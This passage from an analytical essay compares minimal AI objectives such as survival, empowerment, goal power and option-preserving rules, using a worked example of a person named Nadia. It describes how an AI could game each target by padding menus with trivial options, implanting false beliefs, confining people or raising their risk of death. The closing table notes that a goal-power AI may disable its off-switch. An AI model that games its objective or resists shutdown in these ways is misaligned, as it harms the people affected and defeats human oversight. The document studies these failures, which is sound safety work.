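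*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) raises a different problem for agents that try to keep their future as varied as possible. Experiments usually treat death as a state with zero entropy, but physical entropy rises when a body breaks down. Death ought therefore to attract these agents unless they have a built-in distinction between themselves and their surroundings. Empowerment avoids the problem because it counts only variation that a person's own actions control.

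### Adding up the years

A 40% annual risk of death looks much worse over more than one year. The one-year formula doesn't reflect this because it is the same as the formula for an *erasure channel*, which delivers each symbol intact with probability S and otherwise loses it. *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (2026) shows that observing the same symbol repeatedly raises the capacity towards log₂ k, because a copy eventually arrives. Nadia can't try again after she dies, but under the one-year score, her death is no worse than a lost message.

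*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes empowerment as an attempt to find a *local* score that would help organisms survive. Local means that the score isn't meant to guide behaviour over the very long term, and that death itself doesn't affect it.

The AI could instead add up Nadia's empowerment over all future years. If it keeps to the same policy, she survives t years with probability Sᵗ, so the total is

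(S + S² + S³ + …) × log₂ k = S / (1 − S) × log₂ k

The fraction S / (1 − S) is the average number of full years she survives, which is 99 in ordinary life and 1.5 in dangerous abundance. The totals are therefore 594 bits for ordinary life and 18 bits for dangerous abundance, which reverses the ranking. Counting only the first two years is enough to reverse it, with 11.82 bits for ordinary life and 11.52 for dangerous abundance.

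*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar sum for effective empowerment, in which later moments count for less. If each year counts γ times as much as the year before, ordinary life has more total empowerment than dangerous abundance when γ is above about 0.35.

Heitzig and Potham's robot would also reject dangerous abundance if it looked a year ahead, because its long-term score adds up shortfalls over time instead of counting only one person's present goal power. With ξ, η and ρ at 1, no discounting, and two moments a year apart, ordinary life scores 4.58 bits and dangerous abundance scores 1.32, if the robot keeps counting Nadia after her death, with 0 bits at every moment.

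Adding up empowerment over the years can also make the shelter outscore ordinary life again. Suppose the AI lets Nadia choose between two colours for the shelter's walls each year, so that k is 2 instead of 1. The shelter then scores 1 bit for a single year. But at the shelter's level of risk, she would survive for 9,999 years on average, so her total empowerment would be 9,999 bits, compared with 594 in ordinary life.

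The shelter overtakes ordinary life only after about 610 years, so the problem wouldn't arise over a normal lifespan, but it could if the AI expected to cure ageing or applied the same calculation to a community that lasts for centuries. Discounting prevents the problem only if γ is below about 0.998. With γ at 0.95, ordinary life scores about 100 bits, the shelter with two wall colours 20, and dangerous abundance 17. However, Jacob Cannell's argument that empowerment approximates what people want is strongest when γ is very close to 1, which is also when the shelter outscores ordinary life.

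### A survival limit combined with empowerment

Designers could avoid adding up the years by combining survival with options. The AI would consider only policies that give Nadia at least a 98% chance of surviving the year and choose the one with the most empowerment.

This combined rule excludes dangerous abundance. It allows the shelter but ranks it below ordinary life with either one wall colour or two. The rule therefore does better than survival alone or one-year empowerment alone. However, the padded menu still scores highest, at 11.88 bits, and misery still ties with ordinary life.

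The AI also has a reason to take as much risk as the limit allows. A policy with a 98% chance of survival and 67 outcomes gives her 5.945 bits of empowerment, more than the 5.940 of ordinary life. The AI would therefore raise her risk of death from 1% to 2% to give her three more outcomes.

A limit based on the risk she would face without the AI would prevent this. It would also work better for a patient whose chance of surviving the year is 95% even under the best available treatment. No policy for that patient would meet the fixed limit, so the designers would need another rule for what to do.

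### Removing the padding

The padded menu may not harm Nadia. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) studies ways of making decisions in which people can't gain by misreporting what they want. A person in this setting always gets her favourite available option, so adding options without removing any can't make her worse off. This doesn't account for the time Nadia spends looking through 4,096 entries.

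Padding is mainly a problem because it gives the AI little reason to do anything useful. A 65th real outcome would raise Nadia's empowerment by about 0.02 bits, while the wrapping paper raises it by 5.94 bits, so an AI that could do only one would choose the wrapping paper.

Basteck and Lojkine offer a way to merge trivial variants. Two outcomes count as the same for a person if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. The 64 colours of wrapping paper would then count as one, as long as the designers did not list a taste for particular colours among her possible preferences.

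Fayard and colleagues' proposed measure also doesn't increase when someone gains an option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. For example, being able to hop to work on one leg adds nothing for someone who can walk there.

If the AI could identify all the trivial variants, the padded menu would fall to 5.94 bits and tie with ordinary life, misery and the implanted belief. If the AI then picked one of the four at random, Nadia would have a 50% chance of ending up in constant pain or with a false belief that controlled her choices. Using effective empowerment would remove the implanted belief from the tie, but not misery.

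Fayard and colleagues' method could distinguish misery from ordinary life, because it describes each option by how well a person does on several aspects of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility. If one aspect were freedom from pain, every outcome under misery would be worse than the same outcome in ordinary life. But the designers would have to choose the aspects, so this would no longer be a minimal target. The method also uses the person's own valuation of each option, which an implanted belief could change.

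Basteck and Lojkine prove that freedom and welfare are closely connected under certain conditions. One system gives a person a menu that includes everything on another system's menu in every case if and only if it makes her at least as well off in every case. The result doesn't help with misery, because an outcome with pain is different from the same outcome without it, so neither menu includes the other. It doesn't help with the implanted belief either, because the proof assumes that she gets what is best for her from her menu. They also note that a person without any power, such as a slave with a benevolent master, can have high welfare.

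### Scoring the losses instead

An AI that had to avoid destroying options would treat the six policies differently. Suppose it takes ordinary life as its baseline and measures how much less reliably Nadia can reach each of the 64 ordinary outcomes. This is the relative reachability formula, applied to what she can reach instead of what the AI can reach. If both the shelter's single outcome and the 64 ordinary outcomes are among those available in dangerous abundance, and the shelter's outcome is one of the ordinary 64, the average losses are:

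| Policy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Sealed shelter | 0.97 |
| Dangerous abundance | 0.39 |
| Padded menu, misery or implanted belief | 0 |

The AI has no reason to pad the menu, because new outcomes don't reduce the penalty. It also doesn't need a separate limit on the risk of death, since a higher risk makes every outcome less reliable. This is a clear improvement on the combined rule, but the AI could still cause misery or implant the belief if doing so helped with its task.

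If the AI's model recorded whether Nadia was in pain, misery would also incur a penalty, because she could no longer reach any of the 64 outcomes without pain. But the same penalty would discourage permanently curing someone already in pain, because after the cure they could no longer reach the outcomes with pain. A rule about severe suffering would avoid this problem.

### Mistakes people can correct

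Every target gets some policy wrong, so a different defence of minimal targets is that they leave people able to correct mistakes. If designers choose a bad score, people can notice and replace it as long as they are alive and have some power.

Some people use this kind of option value argument to support preventing extinction, even if they doubt that the future will be good. They argue that humanity can keep civilisation going while it learns more, and end it later if necessary.

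*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people in the worst futures are unlikely to have the power or motivation to correct them. If they had both, those futures probably wouldn't be so bad. The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who points out that if thoughtful altruists end up in charge, they will already have avoided most bad futures.

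For example, suppose 80 of 100 possible mistakes would each do 1 unit of harm and the other 20 would each do 50. If people correct 90% of the small mistakes but only 5% of the large ones, they correct 73 of the 100 mistakes but prevent only about 11% of the harm.

The objection is strongest against a target that protects only survival. One commenter on the post notes that the objection concerns the option value of preventing extinction, not every attempt to preserve options. A target that protects people's power gives them part of what they need to correct a mistake.

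Nadia's case shows that power isn't always enough. In the shelter, she would want to change the arrangement but couldn't. Under misery, she would also want to change it, but could only if one of the 64 outcomes gave her some influence over the AI. Under the implanted belief, she might have that influence and never use it. A friend or an independent auditor might notice what had happened to her, but not if the AI had convinced them too.

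Other people may also use their power badly. Another commenter points out that the freedom to choose a better future includes the freedom to lose control and cause a terrible one. A third worries that even thoughtful humans in control of the future could punish people harshly or accept enormous suffering for the sake of other benefits. People who are able to correct mistakes may still disagree about what the mistakes are.

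Still, Gloor accepts that the argument from correctable mistakes makes preventing extinction considerably more important, although not overwhelmingly so, partly because later generations will know more. The argument is a good reason to preserve survival and options together, but not to ignore everything else.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Bostrom's maxipok rule. It argues that people can substantially improve the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk, so focusing on that risk alone can lead to poor or even harmful decisions. Nadia's risk of death is the same in ordinary life and in misery, but an AI that could prevent her misery clearly should.

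### How the targets fail

The next table compares the targets by how they handle manipulation and welfare, how an AI could game them, and whether people could still correct a mistake.

| Target | Manipulation | Welfare | Gaming | Could people still correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival objective | Affects the score only if it changes the risk of death | Counts only if it affects survival | Confining people, or defining "human" loosely | Often not, because survivors may have no choices |
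| Empowerment | False beliefs and changed wants don't affect the score | Suffering counts only if it limits what people can do | Adding trivial outcomes | Usually, if they want to |
| Effective empowerment | The score falls when people stop varying their choices, whatever the reason | Suffering counts only if it reduces the influence of what people actually do | Making people indecisive | Sometimes, but predictable people may lose options they would need |
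| Goal power | False beliefs count only if the AI's model of people includes them | Suffering counts if it makes people worse at attaining goals | Adding trivial goals, or using a model that overrates people's abilities | Usually, but the AI may disable its off-switch |
| Rule against destroying people's options | Permits changes to what people want if their options stay open | Permits neglect of people who already suffer | Splitting states to dilute a loss, or choosing a convenient baseline | As far as the baseline allows, if they want to |
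| Survival limit with empowerment | False beliefs and changed wants don't affect the score | Suffering counts only if it limits survival or what people can do | Adding trivial outcomes, or using up the permitted risk | Usually, if they want to |
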